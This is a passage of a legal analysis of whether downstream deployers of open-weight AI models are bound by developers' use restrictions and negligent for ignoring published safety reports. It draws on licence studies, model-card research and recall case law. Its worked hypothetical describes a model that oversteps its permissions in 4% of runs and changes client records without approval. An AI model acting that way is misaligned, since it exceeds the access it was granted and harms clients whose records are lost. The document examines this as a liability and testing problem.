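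The integrator made no promise that the developer could enforce as a beneficiary. If the fine-tuner had passed on the restriction, the developer could have argued that it was a beneficiary of the integrator's promise to follow it. A clause naming the developer as entitled to enforce the restriction would have made that argument much easier.

The client could instead try to enforce the fine-tuner's promise to the developer. It has a better argument than the payroll employee, since the restriction exists largely to protect people whose records the model might damage. But a court may doubt that the developer and the fine-tuner expected every injured client of every later user to be able to sue. A clause saying that only the parties have rights under the contract would make the claim even harder to win.

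A California case may clarify when recipients of open-source software can enforce its licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio television containing Linux and asked for the source code, which the licence requires companies to share. Vizio refused, and the Conservancy sued in 2021 as a third-party beneficiary. In December 2023, a judge held that copyright law did not override the contract claim and declined to rule for Vizio without a trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

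Two years later, the judge tentatively found a simpler basis for the claim, a direct contract formed when the nonprofit's systems administrator asked for the code (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*). She tentatively rejected the third-party theory, mostly on procedural grounds. DLA Piper (2026) described the third-party question as still undecided in January, and the nonprofit's case page, last updated in February, gave a trial date of late 2026.

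A win for the nonprofit would help people claim what an open-source licence says they should receive. It would help the client less, because the client wants compensation from the fine-tuner for breaking a promise about how to distribute a model.

### Putting the restriction in the licence or in a separate policy

Some developers put use restrictions in the licence for their weights, as Meta does with Llama. Others release the weights under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, and list forbidden uses in a separate published policy. Chae and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which releases most of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has also published a usage policy, but the Qwen model cards and licences do not mention it.

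A fine-tuner that downloads a Qwen model can answer the separate policy by pointing to the licence, which already allows what it wants to do. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and sets conditions for redistribution, but does not limit how people use the work. Its terms require redistributors to keep certain attribution notices but do not let those notices change the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a separate use policy and that the licence will often override one. The developer would need to show that the fine-tuner had agreed to the policy separately, perhaps when opening an account.

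The table assumes that the developer's restriction requires human approval for changes to records.

| How a firm gets the model | Restriction inside the licence | Permissive licence with a separate policy |
|---|---|---|
| It clicks to accept the licence before downloading | Bound by the restriction and by any duty to pass it on | Free to use the model under the licence, unless it also agreed to the policy |
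| It reads the terms on the developer's page and downloads without clicking | Possibly bound, especially if the page says that downloading means agreeing | Probably not bound, because the licence already allows the download |
| It downloads a copy from someone who left the terms out | Not bound by contract; may infringe copyright if the weights are protected | Not bound by the policy |

The fine-tuner in the worked case is in the first row if it got the weights from an official page with a clickwrap. The integrator is in the last row. If copyright doesn't protect weights, putting the restriction in the licence helps mainly when the developer also requires people to agree before they download.

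A modified model can also come with more than one set of terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released smaller models made by training other companies' models to imitate its own. According to Chae and colleagues, these are covered by both the permissive MIT licence and the original models' terms. An integrator that reads only the MIT licence could miss a restriction in the original terms that its supplier could not remove.

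### An unenforceable restriction as evidence

A published use restriction can help prove that someone knew of a danger even if it binds nobody. The client can show that a person wrote or read the restriction whether or not it is an enforceable contract.

This is easiest to prove against the developer. If it wrote that nobody should let the model change records without approval, a court could infer that it had foreseen damage to records. But under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the client generally cannot use a precaution the developer took after the loss to prove that the developer was negligent or should have given a warning. A restriction that the developer added a week after the client lost its records would therefore be of little use for that purpose.

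The client could offer the restriction against the fine-tuner as evidence of what the fine-tuner had read. The hearsay rule would not prevent this, because it covers only statements offered to prove that they are true. The client would need some evidence that the fine-tuner saw the restriction, such as a record that it accepted the licence. If the fine-tuner copied the developer's description of the model and deleted only the paragraph about human approval, the deletion would suggest that someone had read that paragraph.

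How well a restriction proves notice of a risk depends on its wording. A "No skating" sign may mean that the ice is thin, or that the owner dislikes noise. Many developers forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competitor, which has nothing to do with safety. A fine-tuner might infer from a general ban on "high-risk uses" that the developer was worried about something, but not that the model might alter records without permission. As the men in *Doe* found, notice of a general risk may not be notice of the particular one. A restriction that mentions record changes is better evidence, and one that also gives the 4% figure contains a warning.

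None of this proves what the integrator knew if it saw only the fine-tuner's version. If one of its engineers had read the original licence while comparing models, the client could use that as evidence of what it knew, even though the developer could not enforce the restriction against the integrator.

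## Does safety information reach downstream firms in practice?

Safety information often reaches downstream firms incomplete or not at all. Nearly all popular open-weight models have a model card, but many cards contain little about risk, and documentation tends to shrink when someone modifies a model. Developers who build a model into an application usually drop its notices. Researchers have hardly studied whether anyone reads the cards.

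Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where researchers can collect model cards and licences in bulk. Few open-weight models come near SB 53's compute threshold, and Chae and colleagues conclude that the act does not apply to most of them. Their model cards are therefore mostly voluntary, and may be written differently from the reports that California requires of the largest developers.

### What popular model cards contain

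Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and checked what came with each one.

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) | 106 | 21.2% |

The last row leaves out Alibaba's separate usage policy for its Qwen models. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including it would have roughly doubled the share to 40%.

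The safety figure needs more caution because it appears to rest on a keyword search, and some of the keywords are very general. The search covers twelve categories of risk, which the researchers took from a guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the one for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions "improved translation capabilities" would count in both. This may help explain why 256 cards, just over half, seem to discuss weapons of mass destruction.

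The search can also miss real warnings. Suppose the developer in the worked case had written, "The model exceeded its permissions in 4% of test runs. A person should approve every change it makes to records." Neither sentence contains any of the keywords, so the search would not have counted this warning, even though it would be very useful to an integrator.

A keyword count cannot show whether a warning is accurate, whether a firm could act on it, or whether anyone read it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They found that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or how the model failed. An integrator could not use such a disclaimer to decide which jobs need human approval.

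Studies differ widely on how often model cards include safety information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that, of 500 cards inspected manually, 96% lacked information on bias, risks and limitations and 99% lacked any on out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that a keyword check found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. One of them, for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different samples, and the second sample was very small. A lawyer who cites any of these figures should explain what the researchers counted.

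A firm cannot assume that a popular model is well documented. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords a card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more of the keywords, and Qwen cards tended to contain fewer.

### What happens to a card when someone modifies the model

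The fine-tuner in the worked case left out the developer's warning. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but there is good evidence that model cards get shorter when models are modified. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and used page tags to link modified models to the "parent" models they came from. Where both had a card, the parent's was on average about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters.

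About 30% of the modified models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically." Laufer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning software produces these cards. A fine-tuner can therefore publish a model with a respectable-looking card without writing any of it.

A shorter card can still lead readers to the same information, because the fine-tuner may link to the parent's card instead of copying it. The researchers measured length, so their results don't show whether the missing text was about safety, performance or installation.

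The link to the parent model matters more than the length, and it is often missing. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of Hugging Face models have no documented parentage. Some of these are presumably original models with no parent, so the figure overstates how many fine-tuners fail to credit one. But parentage tags depend almost entirely on uploaders being honest and careful.

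People can sometimes identify a model's parent without the uploader's help, because fine-tuning usually leaves traces of the original in the weights. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 on signals that survive fine-tuning. In September 2024, people who compared the weights of Reflection-70B, a model marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, found that the claims about it did not hold up. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that similarity alone is not enough for checking a licence, because the checker has to establish which model came from which, sometimes over several generations. A company with machine-learning specialists might manage this, but a small firm that sells billing software probably would not think of it.

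### What happens to a licence when someone builds an application

Unlike most safety warnings, licences often require recipients to pass certain text on. If that text still gets lost, there is little reason to expect firms to pass on a voluntary warning.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It grouped licences into categories by the obligations they impose and checked whether each category carried over along the chain. The category for AI-specific licences, such as Llama's and OpenRAIL, carried over in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with this type of licence, and declared a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped the category. Permissive licences kept their category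 through the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss because the researchers compared only licence labels. An application's developer can put its own code under a permissive licence and still include the model's terms in a separate file, which that comparison would miss.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of models labelled with one of three common permissive licences lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models that did come with the full text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of applications included a licence text and copyright notice of some kind, so application developers evidently know how to include such documents but rarely do so for the models they use.

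Estimates of how often missing terms breach a licence vary widely with the method, and a court might not agree with any of the rules behind them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied a set of compatibility rules from the European Commission, and was 1.1% under another research team's rules. They attribute the gap to the terms in AI-specific licences, which the older rules do not cover.

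All three licence studies come from the same group at Queen's University and use similar methods, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also favour popular models. The two 2026 studies could follow only models whose training data is declared, which is the case for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. None of the studies covers applications that companies keep private, which include most commercial products of the kind the integrator sells. Those companies may have lawyers who check licences, or they may be just as careless.

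The model's name often remains in an application's source code even when its licence does not. The researchers found the applications by searching GitHub for code that loads a model by its full name, such as microsoft/codebert-base. Anyone who can read that code can look up the model's card in a few seconds. The client in the worked case could not, because it bought a hosted records service and never saw its code.

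### When the developer's report no longer describes the model

A fine-tuner that copies the developer's whole report can still mislead people, because the report covers only the original model. For example, training a model to handle medical invoices may also change how likely it is to ask before editing a record, even if the fine-tuner didn't intend it to.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models that would state this directly. Its safety information would apply to only one release. The card would also include a warning that a model's safeguards can weaken after very little extra training, and a request that fine-tuners repeat the safety tests on their own versions.

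The original report still has some value, because a modified model can inherit its parent's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts designed against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed against unrelated models did. So a firm using a fine-tuned model has good reason to take the parent's known faults seriously, though the experiment does not show that every type of fault carries over.

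In the worked case, the client could use the developer's report to argue that a careful firm would have tested the fine-tuner's version for this fault, but it could not use the 4% figure to prove how often that version fails.

Testing for a change can be quick. Suppose the integrator runs the modified model on 100 sample records, two days' work at its normal rate, and the model exceeds its permissions ten times. If the true rate were still 4% and the runs were independent, ten or more failures would occur only about 0.7% of the time, so the integrator would have strong evidence that its version was worse than the one in the report. But it would need to know about the fault to design the test, and the fine-tuner left out the report that describes it.

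### What large developers disclose to deployers

Large developers disclose less than they used to, according to the main attempt to measure this, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36.

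Part of the fall may come from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

A company's total score is a poor guide for an integrator, because 34 of the indicators concern how the company built the model, including its training data and energy use. Only a few bear directly on a firm deploying someone else's model:

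- whether the developer provides documentation for responsible use by downstream developers
- whether it recommends protections that downstream developers can use against attacks
- whether it publishes a change log and explains how it numbers and retires versions
- whether it discloses the quantisation of the model that customers receive.

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters less precisely so that the model costs less to run. It can slightly change the model's behaviour, so a customer may not be using quite the version the developer tested. A developer with a score of 40 might satisfy all of these indicators or none of them.

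In the Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish evaluations of their models' risks but often explain too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. An integrator that reads the 4% figure might therefore be unable to tell whether the developer tested the model on anything like client records.

### Whether anyone reads the cards

There is very little direct evidence about who reads model cards. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reports interviews about how people who create, adapt or deploy generative AI models document them. It does not establish whether the firms that use those models read that documentation.

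Download counts don't measure how many people read a model's safety information. A program can fetch a model from Hugging Face by name without anyone opening the model's page, and an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times. Records of page visits would be better evidence, but a visitor may copy the installation command and leave without reaching the section on limitations.

Chae and colleagues consider the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices and nutrition labels, often fail to inform the people they are meant for. They answer that model cards are meant for a more technically capable audience than consumer notices are. That seems true, but they offer no evidence that this audience reads the cards. The licence studies give some reason to doubt that it does, since the people who left out the models' notices were also software developers.

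They also suggest requiring people to acknowledge a model's safety information before they can download the model. This would not guarantee that anyone read the information, but it would record that a particular account had been shown it, which is more than a public web page provides.

### How much work a search would take

The effort depends mostly on what a firm knows at the start.

| What the firm has | How it could look for safety information | What might stop it |
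|---|---|---|
| The original model and its name | Open the developer's card or report | The document may not mention the fault |
| A modified model that names its parent | Read both cards and test the modified version | The parent's test results may no longer apply |
| A modified model that names no parent | Ask the fine-tuner, or pay a specialist to compare weights | The fine-tuner may not reply, and the comparison may be inconclusive |
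| A finished product that does not name its model | Ask the supplier which model it uses | The supplier may refuse to say |

In the first case, a search can take very little time. Laufer and colleagues found that the cards they collected had a median length of 238 words, which takes about a minute to read. Documents from the largest developers can be far longer, but a firm can search them for the few subjects that matter to it, such as permissions and human approval.

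An integrator needs answers to only a handful of questions about one model. The 2025 Transparency Index took a year to produce, but it involved checking 100 indicators for each of 13 companies and corresponding with many of them, so the time it took doesn't show that safety information is very hard to find. Wan and colleagues also used AI agents to find information about some of the companies and found that they helped, though people still had to review what the agents retrieved. An integrator could also use agents but would have to check their results too.

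A client suing the integrator could use this evidence to show that opening a named model's card takes little effort. The integrator could use it to show that tracing an unlabelled copy is much harder, and that it would have learned little from many cards even if it had read them. Negligence law determines how much searching the integrator was expected to do.

None of these studies can prove what one firm knew. An integrator may never have opened a model's card, even though 99.6% of popular models have one, and it may have seen a model's notices even though few applications keep them. Automatically generated cards also make it harder to judge what the fine-tuner knew. If software filled in the original model's name, that name is weak evidence that anyone at the fine-tuner read the developer's report, and a warning may be missing because the software left it out, not because someone deliberately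 deleted it. The client would do better to ask for the firm's own records, such as a saved copy of the report, a message in which an engineer mentions the 4% figure, or a test plan designed to check for the fault.

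## Is a deployer negligent if it ignores published safety information?

A deployer can be negligent for ignoring published safety information if a careful firm in its position would have read it and acted on it. A client suing the deployer must show that the deployer's duty of care included checking for this information, but does not need a statute that treats the deployer as having read it. Courts are likely to expect less checking from a reseller than from an integrator or a fine-tuner.

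### What the client has to prove

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides negligence into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff must show that each element is more likely than not.

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to establish. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage. The duty does not come from a contract, so a company that fine-tunes a model may owe it even to a client it has never heard of.

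Breach means failing to take reasonable care, judged by an objective standard. Choi writes that someone who builds AI models could not excuse a failure by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique, though a court would not expect them to apply cutting-edge research. Reading a supplier's documentation is much closer to using a common technique than to applying cutting-edge research. The client cannot establish breach simply by showing that the deployer violated a statute, because none of the three state AI laws requires a deployer to read anything.

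A defence that nobody in the integrator's trade reads these reports would resemble one that failed in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs sailed into a gale off the Atlantic coast and lost the coal barges they were towing. Forecasters had broadcast warnings by radio, but neither tug had a working set, and most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs responsible, because a whole trade can lag behind in adopting a sensible precaution. Strictly, the case was about the tugs' seaworthiness, but lawyers have long cited it on negligence.

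Choi suggests that AI developers may be better judged as doctors and lawyers are, by the customs of their profession. Courts use that standard because experts often disagree about best practice. If courts extended it to integrators, the evidence that application developers routinely drop model notices would help the defence. But this reason for deferring to custom doesn't apply here, because no school of thought recommends ignoring safety documents.

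Damage may be the hardest element for the client to prove. Courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to their contractual remedies, though Choi notes that a minority allow such claims within limits and that data breach cases are an exception. The client will want to argue that its records were property and that the model damaged them. Courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether electronic data can suffer physical damage. If the loss does not count as property damage, the client will have to rely on its contract with the integrator. If the integrator promised in that contract to run the service with reasonable care, the court would again have to decide what a careful firm would have read.

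### "Reason to know" and "should know"

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 12 defines "reason to know" and "should know" much as *Doe* and *Buschlen* did. "Reason to know" depends on information a person already has, whereas "should know" can require them to look for more.

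An integrator that never opened the developer's report may therefore have no reason to know the 4% figure, but it should still know the figure if a prudent firm would have opened the report before letting the model edit clients' records without approval.

Negligence can resemble constructive notice because both can hold a deployer responsible for a fact it never learned. But if a statute made the report constructive notice, the deployer could not defend itself by showing that the report was hard to find or that few firms would have looked. In a negligence case, a client suing the deployer offers the report only as evidence that the information was available on a particular page by a particular date, and a jury decides whether the deployer should have opened that page.

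The same report can therefore count against one firm and not another. A café that uses the model to draft menus has no reason to study how often the model oversteps its permissions. A firm with an unlabelled copy may have been unable to find the report with reasonable effort. The integrator could also show that it saw no unauthorised changes in 5,000 careful trials of its own, which would have given a prudent firm less need for the developer's figure.

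### Businesses that did not check for a recall

A business that handles a vehicle without checking for recalls is much like a deployer that hasn't read a published safety report. The manufacturer has announced a dangerous defect, and anyone with the vehicle's identification number can look it up. Courts have reached different results in such cases, depending largely on the type of business.

The Supreme Court of Texas (2008), in *New Texas Auto Auction Services v. Gomez de Hernandez*, ruled for an auction house that had sold a sport utility vehicle a few weeks after the manufacturer recalled its tyres. The vehicle passed through two more businesses before reaching a motorist, who died when a tyre failed and the vehicle rolled over. The court accepted that ignoring a recall could lead to severe injury, but held that auctioneers had no duty to discover and remedy unknown dangers. It reasoned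 that such a duty would force them into a side business of finding and repairing defects. It also noted that the dealers who bought at the auction had at least as much access to recall information and prepared the vehicles for sale to the public.

Seven years later, a federal judge in the same state ruled the other way on different facts. Matthew Storm had his Chevrolet pickup towed to AutoNation, an authorised General Motors dealer, because of a flat tyre. AutoNation fitted the spare and returned the truck without mentioning an open recall for a part that could start a fire even when the truck was parked. Eight months later, the truck caught fire in his garage. His insurer paid for the damage and sued.

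In *Nationwide Property & Casualty Insurance Company v. General Motors LLC* (2015), Judge Gregg Costa of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that AutoNation had a duty to check for recalls. Typing the vehicle's identification number into its computer would have taken "a few minutes", AutoNation was already in the repair business, and General Motors paid dealers for recall work. The judge weighed that small burden against the risk of a serious and highly foreseeable fire. He denied AutoNation's request for judgment without a trial, but the insurer still had to prove the rest of its case.

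The reseller in the worked case looks more like the auction house, because it passes on a model it did not make and the integrator that buys from it can find the developer's report just as easily. The integrator seems closer to AutoNation, because it works with one model every day and can look up that model by name in minutes.

But AutoNation also received recall bulletins from General Motors, and its dealer agreement already required the check. The integrator has no such relationship with the developer. A recall notice is also easier to act on because it identifies a defect and gives the dealer instructions, while a safety report may list a 4% failure rate among dozens of other results.

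Other recall cases depended on what the seller knew. Costa quoted an earlier Texas court's remark, not essential to its decision, that a dealer's duty to carry out recall work "arose from its knowledge of the recall." In *James Gennaro vs. General Motors*, a man hurt when his Buick caught fire claimed that a dealer should have checked for a recall. The trial court dismissed an early version of that claim because he had not alleged that anything put the dealer on notice that his car needed the work, but it allowed him to amend. Costa also distinguished a ruling under Mississippi law that dealers need not notify past customers about recalls issued after a sale. By analogy, a reseller might have to disclose a fault it knows about when it sells access, but might not have to monitor the developer's website for former customers.

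Some buyers have done better under consumer statutes. A California appeals court reinstated Tammy Gutierrez's suit against CarMax for selling her a recalled used car, ruling that she had a valid claim under state laws, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Buyer Beware*.

Legislatures have settled the question for some products. Federal law prohibits selling a consumer product under a recall that the seller or manufacturer has publicly announced in consultation with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, *Meijer Agrees to Pay 2 Million Dollar Civil Penalty*). For penalties, a retailer acts "knowingly" if it should have known the product was recalled (Mondaq, *Home Depot Agrees to $5.7 Million Civil Penalty*). The agency's staff alleged that Home Depot sold about 2,816 recalled items because it failed to identify and quarantine them. A public announcement can therefore create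 a duty for retailers that never read it, but only because Congress banned the sale of recalled products.

Consumer Reports found that used-car dealers have no equivalent federal duty to check for open recalls. For *On the Road Again, Despite Dangerous Defects*, Checkbook looked up 600 used vehicles advertised online and found unrepaired recalls on 227 of them, or about 38%. Sellers had not fixed these defects even though they could easily look them up in a free public database. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that following this common practice would not automatically excuse them in a negligence suit.

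### Resellers and the innocent-seller rules

Under section 402 of the Restatement, a seller of goods made by someone else is not negligent merely for failing to inspect or test them if it neither knows nor has reason to know that they are dangerous. Under section 401, such a seller that does know, or has reason to know, must take reasonable care to warn the people the goods may endanger or otherwise protect them.

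Neither section uses "should know", so a reseller has a good defence if it never opened the report, but not if it read the report and said nothing. Complaints can also give a reseller reason to know. If three customers report that the model deleted files without permission, the reseller should tell a fourth before selling it access. The analogy is imperfect because section 401 covers bodily harm from goods, and the client lost records through a hosted service.

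Many states also have "innocent seller" statutes, which protect sellers that did not make the product. In Texas, which has one of the stronger versions, *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 82.003* provides that such a seller is not liable for harm the product causes unless the injured person proves one of seven exceptions. One exception applies if the seller actually knew of the defect when it supplied the product and the defect caused the harm. Evidence that a careful reseller would have read the report does not satisfy that test. The injured person cannot avoid the test by suing for negligence, because *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 82.001* defines a products liability action to include negligence claims.

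New Jersey holds sellers to a stricter standard. HBSDealer's *Court ruling points to need for retailers to be vigilant* describes a customer who bought a car battery from Pep Boys and was holding it when it exploded. His lawyer argued that the heat-sealed packaging had stopped it from venting. The judge ruled that Pep Boys could not use the state's protection for sellers because its management knew or should have known of the danger.

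| Rule | What removes the reseller's protection | If it never opened the report | If several customers had complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement sections 401 and 402 | It knew or had reason to know of the danger | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Texas section 82.003 | It actually knew of the defect, or another exception applies | Protected | Protected unless the complaints gave it actual knowledge |
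| New Jersey's seller protection | It knew or should have known of the defect | May lose protection | Probably not protected |

Texas's rule gives resellers a reason not to read safety reports, because they stay protected if they read nothing and may learn something that makes them liable if they do. Even a reseller that read the 4% figure could argue that it knew about a limitation of the model, not a "defect", since no model is perfect.

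One exception to the Texas protection applies when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. A reseller of a foreign developer's model could therefore lose its protection without knowing about any fault.

A reseller of hosted access might not qualify as a "seller". In a case about goods sold on Amazon's website, the Supreme Court of Texas held that, in an ordinary sale, the potentially liable "sellers" are those that gave up title to the product at some point in the chain of distribution. A customer who pays for hosted access does not get title to the model. If the reseller is not a seller, it would avoid the liability that applies only to sellers, but it would also lose the statute's protection and would have to argue from *Gomez* that it had no duty to look.

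### Integrators and the parts they choose

An integrator makes its own product, so courts expect it to check the components. The classic case is *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against Buick, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and the company was responsible for the finished car. Buying from a reputable supplier did not excuse Buick from doing simple tests, and it was liable even though it had no contract with MacPherson.

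In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. The court upheld an award to Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who fell ill after decades of exposure to asbestos. It said manufacturers must at least keep up with scientific advances and are "presumed to know what is imparted thereby."

Those words come closer than anything else in negligence law to treating publication as knowledge. A client could argue that a firm selling an AI records service must keep up with published work on the risks of such services, and that the developer's report on its model is the obvious place to start. But the presumption rests on the maker being an expert in its own product, and it does not apply to the public at large. The scientific literature on asbestos had also built up over decades, whereas a developer's report may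 have come out a week before the integrator launched its service.

How much expertise a court expects will depend on the firm. Choi writes that the standard accounts for the knowledge and skill of similar people, so a court might expect doctoral-level training of someone who builds models but much less of someone who cleans data. A small billing-software company doesn't need to understand how to train a frontier model. But if it sells a service that edits records without human supervision, it can't easily argue that it lacked the skill to ask whether the model stays within its permissions.

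Under *MacPherson* and *Borel*, the client can argue separately that the integrator should have read the report and that it should have tested the model. On the assumptions used earlier, a fifty-run trial would have had an 87% chance of revealing at least one overstep. The testing argument works even if the integrator had no way to find the report.

Texas's innocent-seller statute also treats integrators differently from resellers. It does not protect a seller that installed the product on another product if the installation caused the harm. A client could argue that building a model into a records service counts as installing it on another product, although the legislature was probably thinking of physical parts. Even if the exception applies, the client must still prove negligence or another ground for liability.

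A deployer that neither builds nor alters anything is less likely to be negligent. An accountancy firm that subscribes to the records service may not know which model it contains and can usually rely on the integrator to have checked the published safety information. That reliance becomes less reasonable once the firm's files start changing unexpectedly.

### Fine-tuners and what they change

Williams and colleagues list alternatives to directly regulating firms that modify models, one of which is to clarify how tort law applies to those firms. The basic rule is already fairly clear. A fine-tuner must take reasonable care over its own changes, and it cannot blame the developer for a fault it introduced itself.

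If training the model on medical invoices made it less likely to ask before editing, the fine-tuner created that danger. The developer's report would matter mainly as a warning about what to test. A fine-tuner that read the 4% figure had good reason to remeasure the rate after training. If it skipped the report, a court could still ask whether a competent fine-tuner would have read the documentation before altering the model.

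If the fine-tuning changed nothing relevant and the model still oversteps in 4% of runs, the fine-tuner's mistake was removing the warning, which would have taken almost no effort to pass on. Deleting it deliberately is worst because the fine-tuner must have known what it was hiding. Even if software dropped the warning automatically, the fine-tuner may have been careless to publish the model without checking what the software left out.

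Texas's statute separates these two kinds of fault. Under its alteration exception, a seller loses its protection only if its alteration of the product caused the harm. Under its warning exception, a seller can lose protection if it exercised substantial control over a warning that accompanied the product and the inadequate warning caused the harm. The client would use the first exception for a fault introduced by training and the second for a missing paragraph.

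Many people who post modified models are hobbyists. Choi would hold an unpaid hobbyist to the same standard of care as a paid expert, but courts sometimes limit the duty of people who are not in the business of selling. In *Centi v. Fedigan* (2019), a woman had given her old car to a mechanic, expecting him to use it for parts. He sold it instead, and a later owner died in a crash when the airbag did not open. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that an occasional seller must at most warn the person it supplies, and only about known defects that are not obvious. On that approach, a hobbyist who uploads one modified model might owe nothing to an integrator's clients. A company that publishes fine-tuned models every month would have trouble qualifying as an occasional supplier.

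### Putting numbers on reasonable care

Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, also gave American law its best-known formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if *B* < *P* × *L*.

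Suppose, using invented figures, that having a person approve every change would cost the integrator $60,000 a year and prevent the client's $2 million loss.

| | A firm that should know about the fault | A firm entitled to assume the model is much safer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected yearly loss without approval | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly cost of approval | $60,000 | $60,000 |
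| Is it reasonable to do without approval? | No | Yes |

The model is equally dangerous in both columns, but notice changes the probability that a reasonable firm must use when deciding. The two sides of the formula are equal at 3%, so the client needs to show that the information the integrator should have had would have raised its estimate above 3%.

The probability in the formula depends on both the 4% overstep rate in the developer's report and the share of oversteps that would be disastrous in the integrator's own service, which the integrator has to estimate. At 50 jobs a day, a 4% rate means about 730 oversteps a year, most of them presumably harmless. A 5% yearly chance of disaster would mean that roughly one overstep in 14,600 destroys valuable records. On the same estimate, a firm entitled to assume an overstep rate of 0.4% would arrive at the 0.5% in the table.

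In the variant with the fine-tuned model, the integrator may have been entitled to rely on that lower figure, because the fine-tuner had removed the warning and nothing else suggested a problem. The client would then have a stronger case against the fine-tuner.

Approval also won't catch every disaster. If the reviewer would stop only half of them, approval saves $50,000 a year in expected losses, which is less than its $60,000 cost. It is worth the cost only if it stops more than 60%. Some precautions make sense even without the report. If daily backups cost $5,000 a year and would prevent almost all of the loss, omitting them would be unreasonable even at the 0.5% estimate. An integrator without backups may therefore be negligent even if nobody could have expected it to find the 4% figure.

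The same reasoning can show whether a firm should have looked for safety information. Suppose reading the report takes an employee an hour, at a cost of $200. If the firm adopts approval as a result, it spends $60,000 to avoid $100,000 in expected losses, a net gain of $40,000 in the first year. Reading the report is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that it will lead to a gain of that size. Hiring a specialist for $20,000 to trace an unlabelled model would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 50%. Most of the expected loss falls on the client, but the formula counts it as the integrator's own.

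Courts rarely have figures this precise, and juries usually hear only that the defendant had to use reasonable care. In *Nationwide*, Costa did the same weighing without numbers, comparing a few minutes at a computer with the risk of a house fire.

### Would reading the report have prevented the loss?

The client must also show that the loss would not have happened without the integrator's carelessness. How hard this is depends on which failure the client blames.

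If the client alleges only that the integrator failed to read the report, the client has to show that reading it would have led the integrator to require approval. The integrator may answer that its managers had already ignored two similar warnings and would have ignored this one. This defence is unattractive, but it could defeat the claim that the failure to read caused the loss.

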